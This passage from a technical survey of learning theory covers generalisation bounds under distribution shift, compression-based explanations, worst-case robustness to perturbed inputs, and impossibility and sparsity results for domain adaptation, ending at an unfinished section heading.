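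Zhu and colleagues also give what they call a PAC-Bayes bound under distribution shift. It concerns a model $h^*$ chosen without looking at a set of $m$ labelled prompts from the target distribution. If the model answers each prompt $k$ times, its true target accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least its measured accuracy on those prompts minus

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

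This is a test-set bound. Because $h^*$ is fixed before the target prompts are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its average scores on them. A second application covers the randomness of the $k$ answers. The proof uses no prior over models and no union bound. Neither the source distribution nor the length of the model's description appears in the result.

With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the gap is 2.4 points at 95% confidence. It would be the same for the one-kilobyte student, its much larger teacher, or a model that had memorised its entire training set. Zhu and colleagues note that the compression penalty disappears, and they list the need for labelled target data as a limitation.

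Each student was tested on the other three tasks, and the theorem gave a certified accuracy for each pairing. In nine of the twelve pairings, the certified accuracy was above the base model's measured accuracy. The student trained on mathematics had a certified accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's, while the student trained on database queries was 4 points below the base model on mathematics. These results are good evidence about transfer, but they depend on marking answers on the new task. Without labels for that task, the theorem would give no guarantee, however short the file.

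### Does a short description explain anything?

The Occam bound holds for any code chosen before the data arrive, so we could give a one-bit name to any network, even one with a trillion weights. If that network then happened to fit the sample, the bound would certify it almost as well as a test set would, but it would not explain why the network worked. Low risk also does not require a short description. The nearest-neighbour rule has to store its training examples, which can take far more bits than there are examples, yet a stability bound can still certify it.

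The reinforcement-learning certificates rule out the possibility that the students succeeded by storing the answers in the update, because a file of 7,726 bits cannot contain the answers to 456,285 mathematics problems. But the file is short because the base model already contains nearly everything the student needs, and the bound treats the base model as given. The bound therefore does not explain how earlier training produced a model that such a small update could improve so much.

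Qiu and colleagues make a stronger case that compression explains generalisation, because their code length changes with training as generalisation does. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, the larger models had lower test losses and tighter bounds. When they trained a model repeatedly on 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. After that, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, which matched the gradual onset of overfitting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the larger models' advantage may come from the extra computation their decoders use. The code also never gets shorter when a model forgets something it learned earlier.

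Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, look for a similar signal in image classifiers. They define *prequential regret*, which can be computed from the course of training alone. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret limits the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on the training algorithm, and that this length gives a generalisation bound. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the correlation between the regret and the generalisation error was above 0.9. This is evidence that networks which generalise better also tend to have shorter descriptions. It does not explain why ordinary training finds such networks on real data. Any explanation has to involve the data as well as the code, since no network can compress random labels.

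## Guarantees against perturbed inputs

Suppose an attacker can replace each input $x$ with any $x'$ from a set $U(x)$, such as all images that differ from $x$ by at most $r$ in every coordinate. The *robust risk* of a predictor is its expected loss at the worst allowed perturbation of each input, and its robust empirical risk is the average of that worst loss over the $n$ training examples. With the 0–1 loss, an example counts as an error if the predictor misclassifies any allowed perturbation of it.

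For a predictor fixed in advance, the worst-case loss on an example is still between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. A held-out test set can therefore certify the robust risk if we can compute the worst-case loss, which we usually can't for a neural network. Attack algorithms search for a perturbation that works, but a failed search does not prove that none exists, so they may underestimate the robust risk. Choosing the predictor from an infinite class adds a second difficulty, because taking the maximum over perturbations can make the class of losses much more complex.

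### Attacking a linear predictor

Take a linear predictor with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, inputs of length at most 1 in $d$ coordinates, and training examples with margin at least $\gamma$. If the attacker may move an input by a distance $r$ in any direction, the best choice is straight against $w$, which lowers the margin by $r$. If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to $r$ (an *$\ell_\infty$ perturbation*), the best choice is to move each coordinate against the sign of its weight:

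$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r} y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle = y\langle w,x\rangle - r\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is 1 if one coordinate has all the weight, and $\sqrt d$ if all $d$ coordinates share it equally. With a million equal weights, changing each coordinate by 0.0001 lowers the margin by 0.1. An input of length 1 spread evenly over a million coordinates has entries of size 0.001, so the attacker has changed each by only a tenth.

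The PAC-Bayes margin bound still works when the attacker can move inputs by at most a distance $r$. The predictor makes a robust error exactly when its margin is at most $r$, so we can repeat the earlier argument with a loss that counts such margins as errors, replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma - r$. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and 100,000 examples, the bound on the ordinary risk was 1.7%. With $r = 0.05$, the bound on the robust risk is 4.6% in any dimension.

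That guarantee covers the fixed predictor $w$, not the noisy one that PAC-Bayes uses in the proof. In a million dimensions, the noise vector has length about 1,000, so an attacker who sees the drawn weights can shift the score by about 50 by moving the input a distance of 0.05. With the posterior mean scaled to length 60, a margin of 0.1 contributes only 6 to the score. The PAC-Bayes theorem also applies to the noisy predictor's robust loss, but that loss is close to 100%.

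### Averaging over perturbations

One way to keep using PAC-Bayes bounds is to replace the maximum over perturbations with an average. In *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021) study majority votes and draw random perturbations for each example from a distribution that may depend on the example. Their *averaged adversarial risk* is the probability that a single perturbation makes the vote wrong, and their *averaged-max risk* is the probability that at least one of $k$ perturbations does. Because the perturbed copies of a training example are not independent, they use a version of the PAC-Bayes theorem for dependent data. They report non-vacuous bounds that can be minimised directly during training.

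The averaged risk and the averaged-max risk cannot exceed the robust risk, but both can be far below it. Suppose a linear predictor has 10,000 equal weights, every example has margin 0.05, and each coordinate moves up or down by 0.01 at random. The changes mostly cancel, so the score typically shifts by 0.01. It shifts by 0.05 in the wrong direction, enough to cause an error, about three times in ten million, so the averaged risk is almost zero. An attacker who chooses all the directions can shift the score by 1, which causes an error on every example, so the robust risk is 100%. The averaged-max risk is only about 0.03% with $k = 1{,}000$ random perturbations and about 25% with a million.

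Viallard and colleagues prove that the robust risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the randomly perturbed examples and the worst-case ones. In the linear example, this distance must be close to 1. In general, we can't estimate it from perturbations drawn before training, because the worst-case examples depend on the final vote. The trainer can draw perturbations near successful attacks on an earlier model, which makes the averaged risk a stricter test, but the guarantee then covers those attacks, not new ones against the final vote.

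### Worst-case bounds for neural networks

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) keeps the maximum over perturbations. It starts from a 2017 bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues, whose proof adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights and shows that the noise rarely changes any margin by much. When an attacker perturbs the inputs, changing the weights also changes the best perturbation, and earlier attempts needed strong extra assumptions to control both changes.

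The solution is to compare the smallest margin in the allowed set before and after the noise. If the noise changes the margin by at most $c$ at every point of the set, it changes the smallest margin by at most $c$ too, even if the minimum moves to another point. The old argument therefore works once it covers inputs of length up to $B + r$ instead of $B$. Leaving out factors for the network's depth and width, the gap between robust risk and robust training error at margin $\gamma$ is at most of order

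$$\frac{B+r}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\Phi}{n}}, \qquad \Phi = \prod_i\|W_i\|_2^2\,\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

Here $\|W_i\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the $i$-th layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector, and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the length of the vector formed by the matrix's entries. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, measuring $B$ by the largest coordinate introduces a factor of the square root of the number of input coordinates.

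Xiao and colleagues measured the gaps and bounds for an image classifier called VGG-19. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound on ordinary gap | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Robust gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Bound on robust gap | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

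A gap cannot exceed 1, so every bound is vacuous. These measurements are from 2023, but the large robust gap was already known. An earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 found 96% robust accuracy on the training set and 47% on the test set.

The attacker only changes $B$ to $B+r$ in the formula, which does not explain why the robust gap is so much larger. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training, which fits the worst-case versions of the training inputs, produces weights with a larger $\Phi$. Their measurements support this only loosely, because the bound grew by the smallest factor on the dataset where the gap grew by the largest. From ordinary to adversarial training, the bound grew by factors of 2.4, 45 and 49 on the three datasets, while the gap grew by factors of 8.6, 5.6 and 3.3.

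### How much more data robustness needs

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, asked how an $\ell_\infty$ attacker affects uniform convergence. They give each training example a random sign and measure how strongly the best-fitting predictor in the class correlates with those signs. This is the *Rademacher complexity*, and it determines the rate of uniform convergence up to constants. Write $C$ for its ordinary value for linear predictors with weight vectors of length at most $W$. With an attacker, it lies between

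$$\max\Big\{C,\ c\,rW\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big\} \quad\text{and}\quad C + rW\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. The extra term comes from $r\|w\|_1$, which the attacker subtracts from every example's margin. In the correlation, this amount multiplies the sum of $n$ random signs, whose typical size is $\sqrt n$, and $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $W\sqrt d$. If we limit $\|w\|_1$ to $W$ instead, the extra term is at most $rW/\sqrt n$ and the dimension disappears. For neural networks with a limit on the product of the layers' stretching factors, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same $\sqrt d$.

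The extra term is not always important. The ordinary complexity is about $W/\sqrt n$ times the typical length of an input, so the extra term is larger only if $r\sqrt d$ exceeds that length. In the example with a million equal weights, $r\sqrt d$ is 0.1 and the inputs have length 1, so the complexity rises by roughly a tenth at most. The loss of margin has a much larger effect. In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ reduced the robust generalisation error, and the robust gap grew with the number of input coordinates.

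As Yin and colleagues recount, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that every learner needs more data to be robust on a particular problem, a result that does not follow from slower uniform convergence alone. The problem's two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ coordinates. A constant number of examples is enough to tell them apart, but doing so robustly takes on the order of $\sqrt d$.

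To see why, let the centres of the clouds be $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation $\tfrac12d^{1/4}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ this is 5. A simple learner reverses the sign of the training inputs from the second cloud, then averages all the inputs to get its weight vector. With a single example, each weight is the correct $\pm1$ plus noise of size 5. The noise mostly cancels across the 10,000 coordinates, so the ordinary error is below 0.1%.

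An attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.5 causes almost no errors against the ideal weights $\theta$, because the attack removes only half the distance between a centre and the boundary. The attack is far more effective against the learned weights, because it exploits every weight, including those that are mostly noise. The absolute values of the learned weights add up to about 40,700, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,300, while the centre contributes only 10,000. The robust error is therefore nearly 100%. When the weights are learned from ten examples, it falls to about 0.4%.

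The attack succeeds until there are about five training examples when $d = 10{,}000$, and about 480 when $d$ is 100 million. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy in both cases.

### Adversarial training and stability

Taking the maximum over perturbations puts kinks in the loss. For a linear predictor, the attacker's term is $r\|w\|_1$. When a weight increases through zero, the attacker reverses the change to that coordinate, and the slope of the term jumps from $-r$ to $r$. Such kinks add the extra term of order $L^2\alpha\sqrt T$ to the stability bound for stochastic gradient descent with $T$ steps of size $\alpha$.

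Regularised learning does not have this problem. The robust loss is a maximum of convex losses, so it is convex, and the proof that $\beta \le 2L^2/(\lambda n)$ does not require a smooth loss. The attacker only increases the Lipschitz constant of the hinge loss, from 1 to $1+r$ if the perturbations have length at most $r$, or to $1+r\sqrt d$ for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. If the whole distribution has margin 0.1 and $r = 0.05$, some weight vector of length 20 has zero robust hinge loss. With 100,000 examples, the expected robust error is then at most $2\times1.05\times20/\sqrt{100{,}000} = 13.3\%$ in any dimension.

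For gradient descent on convex losses, smoothing can restore the better guarantee. A standard method replaces the loss $\ell$ with its *Moreau envelope*,

$$\ell_\tau(w) = \min_v\Big[\ell(v) + \frac{\|v-w\|^2}{2\tau}\Big].$$

This function has no kinks and is at most $\tau L^2/2$ below the original. Its gradient changes by at most $1/\tau$ per unit of distance, so the stability theorem for smooth losses allows steps of size up to $2\tau$. With $L = 1$, 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and $\tau = 0.005$, the stability bound is 0.02. Without smoothing, the extra term alone is of order 1. Smoothing lowers the loss by at most 0.0025, but every step now requires minimising over $v$ an expression that contains the attacker's maximum.

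Jiancong Xiao and colleagues proposed a smoothed form of adversarial training in 2022, motivated by stability. Neural networks remain difficult to analyze because their losses are not convex, and smoothing does not stop two training runs from moving apart exponentially. Xiao, Sun and Luo note that existing stability analyses of adversarial training treat general Lipschitz functions and use nothing specific to neural networks. In practice, long adversarial training can keep lowering the robust training loss while the robust test loss rises. This is consistent with a stability bound that grows with the number of steps, but the bound for ordinary training also grows with that number.

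### When every predictor in the class has weak spots

From here on, $d$ is the VC dimension. In ordinary learning, a finite $d$ is enough for a learner to succeed by minimising the training error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this is no longer true when an attacker can perturb the inputs, even for $d = 1$.

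For a learner with $n$ examples, the construction uses $3n$ points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each predictor labels all these points 1, along with all their perturbations except one at each of $n$ points, which it mislabels as 0. There is one predictor for each choice of $n$ points, and no two predictors mislabel the same perturbation. The predictors cannot shatter any pair of perturbations. If one predictor labels both 0, every other predictor labels both 1, so the two always get equal labels. Otherwise, no predictor labels both 0.

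Let the source produce $2n$ of the points, chosen at random, each with label 1. The predictor with its weak spots at the other $n$ points has zero robust risk. The learner sees at most $n$ of the $2n$ points. Even if it picks a predictor with no weak spots at the points it saw, it can't tell which of the remaining points the source produces. On average, at least half the weak spots are at source points, so the average robust risk is at least 25%. Combining such constructions for every $n$ gives one class that the learner can't learn robustly from any amount of data if it has to return a member of the class.

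A majority vote of any three different predictors solves the problem, because at most one of them mislabels any given perturbation. The vote is not in the class, and learners that return predictors outside the class are called *improper*. Another solution is to ignore a small share of the perturbations around each input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a class whose VC dimension is above a chosen value under the worst-case loss but only 1 under such a relaxed loss.

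The 2019 paper also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension $d$ and any perturbation sets. The learner trains predictors to be robust on small groups of examples, then combines them into a vote that is correct on every perturbation of every example in the sample. As in Moran and Yehudayoff's compression scheme, the number of predictors in the vote depends on the VC dimension $d^*$ of the dual class. The resulting sample bound grows with $dd^*$, up to logarithms, and can be exponential in $d$. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (February 2025) still described the known bounds as exponential.

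### No extra examples in the worst case

Two papers removed the exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples are enough if some predictor in the class has zero robust risk. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same result a month later. They also showed that on the order of $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ are enough when no predictor has zero robust risk. For any perturbation sets, both rates match those of ordinary learning up to constants. Earlier bounds for perturbations within a ball depended on the number of input coordinates, even when they compared the learner only with predictors robust to a larger ball.

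Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner keeps each training example with probability ½, trains a predictor that is robust on the examples kept, and takes a majority vote of the predictors from all possible subsets. Their proof leaves out each of the $n$ examples in turn. An example is *hard* if the vote trained on the other $n-1$ is wrong at some perturbation of it. The proof fixes one such perturbation for each hard example, and $q$ denotes the number of hard examples.

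For each hard example, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a predictor that is wrong at its fixed perturbation. That is at least a quarter of all subsets. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a predictor that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of the $q$ fixed perturbations. Since the class has VC dimension $d$, there are at most $(eq/d)^d$ possible patterns of errors on these $q$ points (for $q > d$), so many subsets must produce the same pattern. But a predictor that errs at a perturbation of an example cannot have trained on that example. All the subsets that produce the pattern must therefore omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do. Hence

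$$2^{q/5} \le 16\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^d,$$

which implies $q \le 60d$. By symmetry, a vote trained on $n-1$ examples has an expected robust risk of at most $60d/n$. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$ this is 0.6%, whether each input has two allowed perturbations or infinitely many.

The computation can still be exponential in $d$. Montasser approximates a similar vote with on the order of $d^* + \ln(1/\delta)$ robust training runs. He also proves that, for some classes, any learner that can use the class only through such runs needs at least $d^*$ of them, however much data it has. For $d = 20$, this minimum can be about two million runs. Half-spaces need far fewer because their $d^*$ is about the same as $d$.

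These results are consistent with the Gaussian example. Learning half-spaces in $d$ coordinates requires on the order of $d$ examples on some distributions, even without an attacker. The two Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy distribution, and the attacker raises the requirement from one example to order $\sqrt d$, which is still below the worst case. The results do not explain the 51% gap on CIFAR-10, because a deep network's VC dimension is usually so large that the bound is vacuous.

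### Does the new compression scheme carry over?

A robust compression scheme keeps a few training examples and uses them to rebuild a predictor that is correct on every perturbation of every training example. In *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025) build one from an ordinary scheme. They replace each example with all its perturbations, give these the example's label, and compress the larger sample. The ordinary scheme may then keep a perturbed point that is not in the training data. To record such a point, they keep the original example and the point's position in the list of that example's perturbations. The position takes $\log_2 M$ bits if each input has at most $M$ perturbations.

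This works with the November 2026 scheme of Cai and colleagues, and gives a total size of order $d^2\log^2d\,\log M$. If each input has $M = 1{,}000$ perturbations, each kept point needs ten extra bits. For a ball of perturbations, $M$ is infinite and the argument gives no bound. Rounding to finite precision helps little, because the number of bits needed to record a perturbed input still grows in proportion to the input dimension. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, and if an attacker may change each by up to 8 in either direction, recording one perturbed image takes about 12,600 bits.

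With a stable scheme, we could avoid this problem by keeping only the original examples. The decoder could generate all their perturbations and run the scheme again, and by stability, removing the perturbations of the other examples would not change the result. But nothing in the new scheme's construction suggests that it is stable. It picks its unlabelled examples with probabilities that depend on the whole sample, so removing an example it did not keep can change which ones it picks.

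Another idea is to group predictors by whether they are robust on each kept example, without recording any perturbed points. But the new scheme needs the number of groups to be small, and in the weak-spot construction that number grows exponentially with the number of points, even though $d = 1$. The 2019 method works for infinite perturbation sets because each of its voters trains on original examples, but it keeps on the order of $dd^*$ examples. Attias and colleagues left open whether a robust scheme can always be as small as an ordinary one, up to a constant factor.

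They also found a robustly learnable class with no robust compression scheme of bounded size. Each input has a twin, and the attacker may swap the two. A predictor that gives the twins different labels cannot be robust on either, so in effect it leaves that input unlabelled. Some learnable classes of such partial predictors are known to have no compression scheme of bounded size. The class must have infinite VC dimension, because otherwise Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme could compress the sample with twins included, with one extra bit per kept example to record which twin to use.

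## Whether stability and compression help when the distribution changes

Stability and compression can both limit the source risk without counting parameters or coordinates. Large-margin linear predictors can have a small source risk for reasons unrelated to dimension. If a small source risk implies a small target risk, their target risk is then also small, whatever the dimension. Whether that implication holds depends on how the two distributions are related, which stability and compression do not constrain.

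An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the red-pixel rule $x \oplus y$ has uniform stability $\beta = 0$ and an empty compression set, so both dimension-free quantities are as small as possible. The rule makes no errors on the source but mislabels every photograph with a yellow pixel. The stability and compression proofs use only examples from the source, so any conclusion about the target needs a further assumption.

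### The weight ratio

Suppose the true label of any given input is the same in the source and the target. The inputs that a predictor mislabels then form an event, and we need the source to produce this event often enough for training to reveal it. Aaronson and colleagues measure this with the *weight ratio*, which Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined in 2012:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf\Big\{\frac{D_s(E)}{D_t(E)} : D_t(E) \ge \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

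If $\rho(\varepsilon) = 0.1$, any event with target probability at least $\varepsilon$ has a source probability at least a tenth as large. A predictor with a target risk of at least $\varepsilon$ therefore has a source risk of at least $\varepsilon\rho(\varepsilon) = 0.1\varepsilon$, so a source risk below this guarantees a target risk below $\varepsilon$.

In the example of the bass camera, murky pictures make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so $\rho$ is 0.2 for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. The predictor with a source risk of 2% has a target risk of at most 10%, compared with the true value of 6%. Here $\rho$ is just the inverse of the largest density ratio, but in general it is more forgiving because it ignores rare events. If 0.1% of the target pictures were of a kind that the source never produces, the largest density ratio would be infinite, while $\rho(0.01)$ would still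 be 0.18. (Germain and colleagues relax the density ratio in another way, by averaging a power of it.)

Any bound on the source risk now gives a bound on the target risk, because a source risk of at most $\varepsilon\rho$ guarantees a target risk of at most $\varepsilon$. When some predictor in the class makes no mistakes, the VC bound requires on the order of $d/(\varepsilon\rho)$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the VC dimension. A stable compression scheme of size $k$ requires on the order of $k/(\varepsilon\rho)$.

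If $\rho = 0.1$ and we want a target risk of 5%, the source risk must be below 0.5%. On data with margin 0.1, the perceptron keeps at most 100 examples. The stable compression bound then requires about 57,000 examples at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of coordinates, compared with 5,900 if the distribution had not changed. For half-spaces in a million coordinates, $d/(\varepsilon\rho)$ is 200 million before constants and logarithms. Compression therefore helps when the distribution changes, provided the weight ratio is not too small.

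The shift increases the number of examples required by the stability bound for regularised learning more, because this bound falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. With the same margin, it requires 160,000 examples for an expected source risk of 5%, and 16 million for 0.5%. A weight ratio of 0.1 therefore multiplies the number of examples by 100, instead of by 10 as for a bound that falls as $1/n$.

No number of examples is enough if every available predictor makes too many mistakes on the source. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that the guarantee can then become meaningless. With a source risk of 5% and $\rho = 0.1$, it allows a target risk of 50%. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for this case. Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest source risk in the class and $\lambda$ the lowest sum of source and target risk that any one predictor achieves. Given enough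 examples, the predictor with the fewest training mistakes has a target risk of at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{opt} + \lambda}{\rho} + \varepsilon.$$

If the best predictor errs on 1% of each distribution, this is $30\% + \varepsilon$ for $\rho = 0.1$.

The weight ratio can also shrink as the number of input coordinates grows. In the earlier example, independent yes-or-no measurements are each "yes" half the time in the source and 55% of the time in the target. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the weight ratio is about 0.08 with 100 measurements but only about 0.000015 with 1,000. With the smaller ratio, the perceptron would need nearly 400 million examples for a target risk of 5%, even though the number of measurements does not appear in its source bound.

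### When adaptation is impossible

If $\rho = 0$, the source may never produce the inputs that a predictor gets wrong, and the argument gives nothing. One might hope that a learner could do better by also looking at unlabelled examples from the target. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make this work:

- the two distributions of unlabelled inputs are similar;
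- some predictor in the class has a low risk on both distributions;
- each input has the same label probabilities in both (covariate shift).

They proved that covariate shift plus only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no target labels.

For example, suppose the source is the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000, all labelled 0, and the target is the even numbers, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both. Thresholds also barely separate the two unlabelled distributions, because every interval contains almost the same share of each. One threshold is perfect on the source and another is perfect on the target, but the two error rates of any single threshold add up to about 1. A learner that relies on the source labels will be wrong on every target number. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) uses a similar example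 to show how weak the covariate shift assumption is.

Reweighting the source examples to resemble the target does not solve the problem of a changing distribution. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that give the learner identical information, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly worsens it on the other.

Even a large weight ratio may not be enough. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume that a known class of VC dimension 1 contains a perfect predictor for the target, that covariate shift holds, and that every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target. For some such class, a learner that achieves a target risk of $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ still needs at least

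$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

examples in total, labelled and unlabelled, where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. For pictures made of 100 black or white pixels and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, that is about 870 trillion.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Let the class contain only "always 0" and "always 1". The source is uniform over the input set $X$, and a random half of the inputs have the label 1. The target is uniform over either the inputs labelled 1 or those labelled 0, so one of the predictors is perfect on it, and the learner has to find out which. It can do little better than guess unless some input appears in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample. By the birthday paradox, this is unlikely until the samples contain about $\sqrt{|X|}$ inputs.

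This does not contradict the transfer argument, because both predictors have a source risk of 50% and neither can get below $\varepsilon\rho$. Ben-David contrasts this hard case with the one where the class fits the source perfectly. There, a positive weight ratio is enough, and the learner needs no target data. In the hard case, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easy to collect. Ben-David and Urner show that the number of labelled source examples needed can then depend on the VC dimension in the usual way.

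Unlabelled target data can also be necessary. If no half-space fits the source well, several may be equally good there, and the best one for the target depends on which regions are more probable under the target. The domain adaptation survey restates a theorem that a learner that must return a half-space cannot succeed without a target sample, however much labelled source data it has, even when the weight ratio is ½ at every point.

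Adaptation is possible if labels rarely change within dense regions, but the bound again depends on the dimension. For inputs in a cube with $d$ coordinates, Ben-David's bound for the nearest-neighbour rule has a term of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ divided by the weight ratio. With 10 coordinates, halving that term takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

### Predictors that use few features

All these results compare the source and target on whole inputs, so the shift in the red-pixel example looks as large as possible. The total variation distance is 1, and the older discrepancy bound is vacuous because the rules $x$ and $x \oplus y$ always agree on the source and never on the target. Yet the rule $x$ transfers perfectly, since it doesn't depend on the pixel.

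Aaronson and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. Suppose that inputs have $N$ features, that the true rule $f$ uses at most $s$ of them, and that the learner considers only predictors that use at most $s$. Let $d_s$ be the VC dimension of the rules available on any fixed set of $s$ features. After on the order of

$$\frac{d_s + s\ln N}{\varepsilon}$$

source examples, up to a logarithmic factor, every such predictor that makes no training mistakes has, with high probability, a risk of at most $\varepsilon$. This holds on the source and on every target that has the same joint distribution of the features that either $f$ or the predictor uses.

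The proof first bounds the source risk with the usual VC argument. There are at most $N^s$ ways to choose the features, so covering all of them adds only about $s\ln N$ to the complexity of the class. It then relates the source risk to the target risk. Whether a predictor $h$ errs on an input depends only on the features that $h$ or $f$ uses, and there are at most $2s$ of these. If they have the same joint distribution in source and target, then $h$ has the same risk on both, even if the distribution of the other features changes. If the distributions only overlap on those features, we can use a weight ratio that compares them on those features alone.

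Compression gives an explicit version for rules that answer 1 when one chosen measurement exceeds a threshold. The one-example scheme for thresholds still works if it also records which measurement was chosen. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the general compression bound on the source risk is 0.19% for 1,000 measurements and 0.26% for a million.

For the 1,000 yes-or-no measurements whose probabilities changed from 50% to 55%, the weight ratio on whole inputs was 0.000015. If $f$ and $h$ each use one measurement, the density ratio on those two is at most $1.1^2 = 1.21$, and the weight ratio is at least 0.83. The bound on the target risk is then only 0.23%, because restricting the number of features prevents many small changes from adding up.

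The theorem does not select the right predictor. With $s = 2$, both $x$ and $x \oplus y$ fit the training photographs, and the guarantee for $x \oplus y$ covers only targets where the pixel stays red. Preferring the rule with fewer features selects $x$. But this preference fails if every cat in the training set has a red pixel and every dog a yellow one, because "dog if yellow" also uses a single feature and makes no mistakes. The theorem remains true, since a target that breaks the link between animals and pixels has a different joint distribution, but the learner can't check whether the joint distribution has changed without knowing which features $f$ uses.

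### Who chooses the features?

Goodman's objection that simplicity depends on vocabulary applies here too. If we describe each stone by the time $t$ and by whether it is an emerald, $e$, the "green" rule uses only $e$ and the "grue" rule needs both features. But if we replace $e$ with a feature that reverses at the chosen date, grue needs one feature and green needs two. Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that we observe the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This assumption is reasonable for many sensors and databases, but it means we have to choose a description instead of a prior.

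They partly relax the assumption with *subspace juntas*, predictors of the form $g(Wx)$, where the matrix $W$ reduces the $N$ input coordinates to $s$ numbers. Rotating the coordinates does not change whether a predictor has this form. The transfer theorem still holds if the source and target agree on the subspace that $h$ and $f$ depend on. But a change of description like Goodman's is not linear, so this version does not cover it.

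Choosing directions instead of coordinates brings back the dependence on the dimension $N$. For functions $g$ built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree, Aaronson and colleagues give an upper bound on the VC dimension that grows in proportion to $sN$ for large $N$. They also show that linear growth in $N$ is unavoidable, since half-spaces through the origin have this form with $s = 1$ and have VC dimension $N$. Without some restriction on $g$, the VC dimension can be infinite even for a single fixed $g$, such as a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1.

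Compression can remove this $N$ when the data have a large margin. The transfer step works with any bound on the source risk, including the perceptron's. That bound is 0.28% for 100,000 examples if we know in advance that the margin is at least 0.1. If the true rule is the sign of $\langle w^*, x\rangle$ and the perceptron returns $w$, then whether $w$ makes a mistake on $x$ depends only on $\langle w^*, x\rangle$ and $\langle w, x\rangle$. The bound therefore holds for every target distribution that has the same joint distribution of these two numbers as the source. But $w$ is a sum of up to 100 signed training examples, so it usually gives some weight to every coordinate, including the irrelevant ones. A change in those coordinates can alter the distribution of $\langle w, x\rangle$, and the bound may then no longer hold.

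Aaronson and colleagues also used US census data from 2024 to test whether sparse predictors transfer better. They trained a linear classifier on 81,451 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, many outside the standard feature set for this task. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights controlled how many columns the classifier used. Accuracy gives equal weight to the two income groups.

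| Columns used | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Held-out accuracy in California hardly changed after the first hundred columns, while accuracy in Texas fell by nearly ten points. The denser classifiers also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. But a weaker penalty also allows larger weights on the columns already in use, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity. Aaronson and colleagues present the result as an association and did not check the theorem's condition on joint distributions.

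### Every target within a budget

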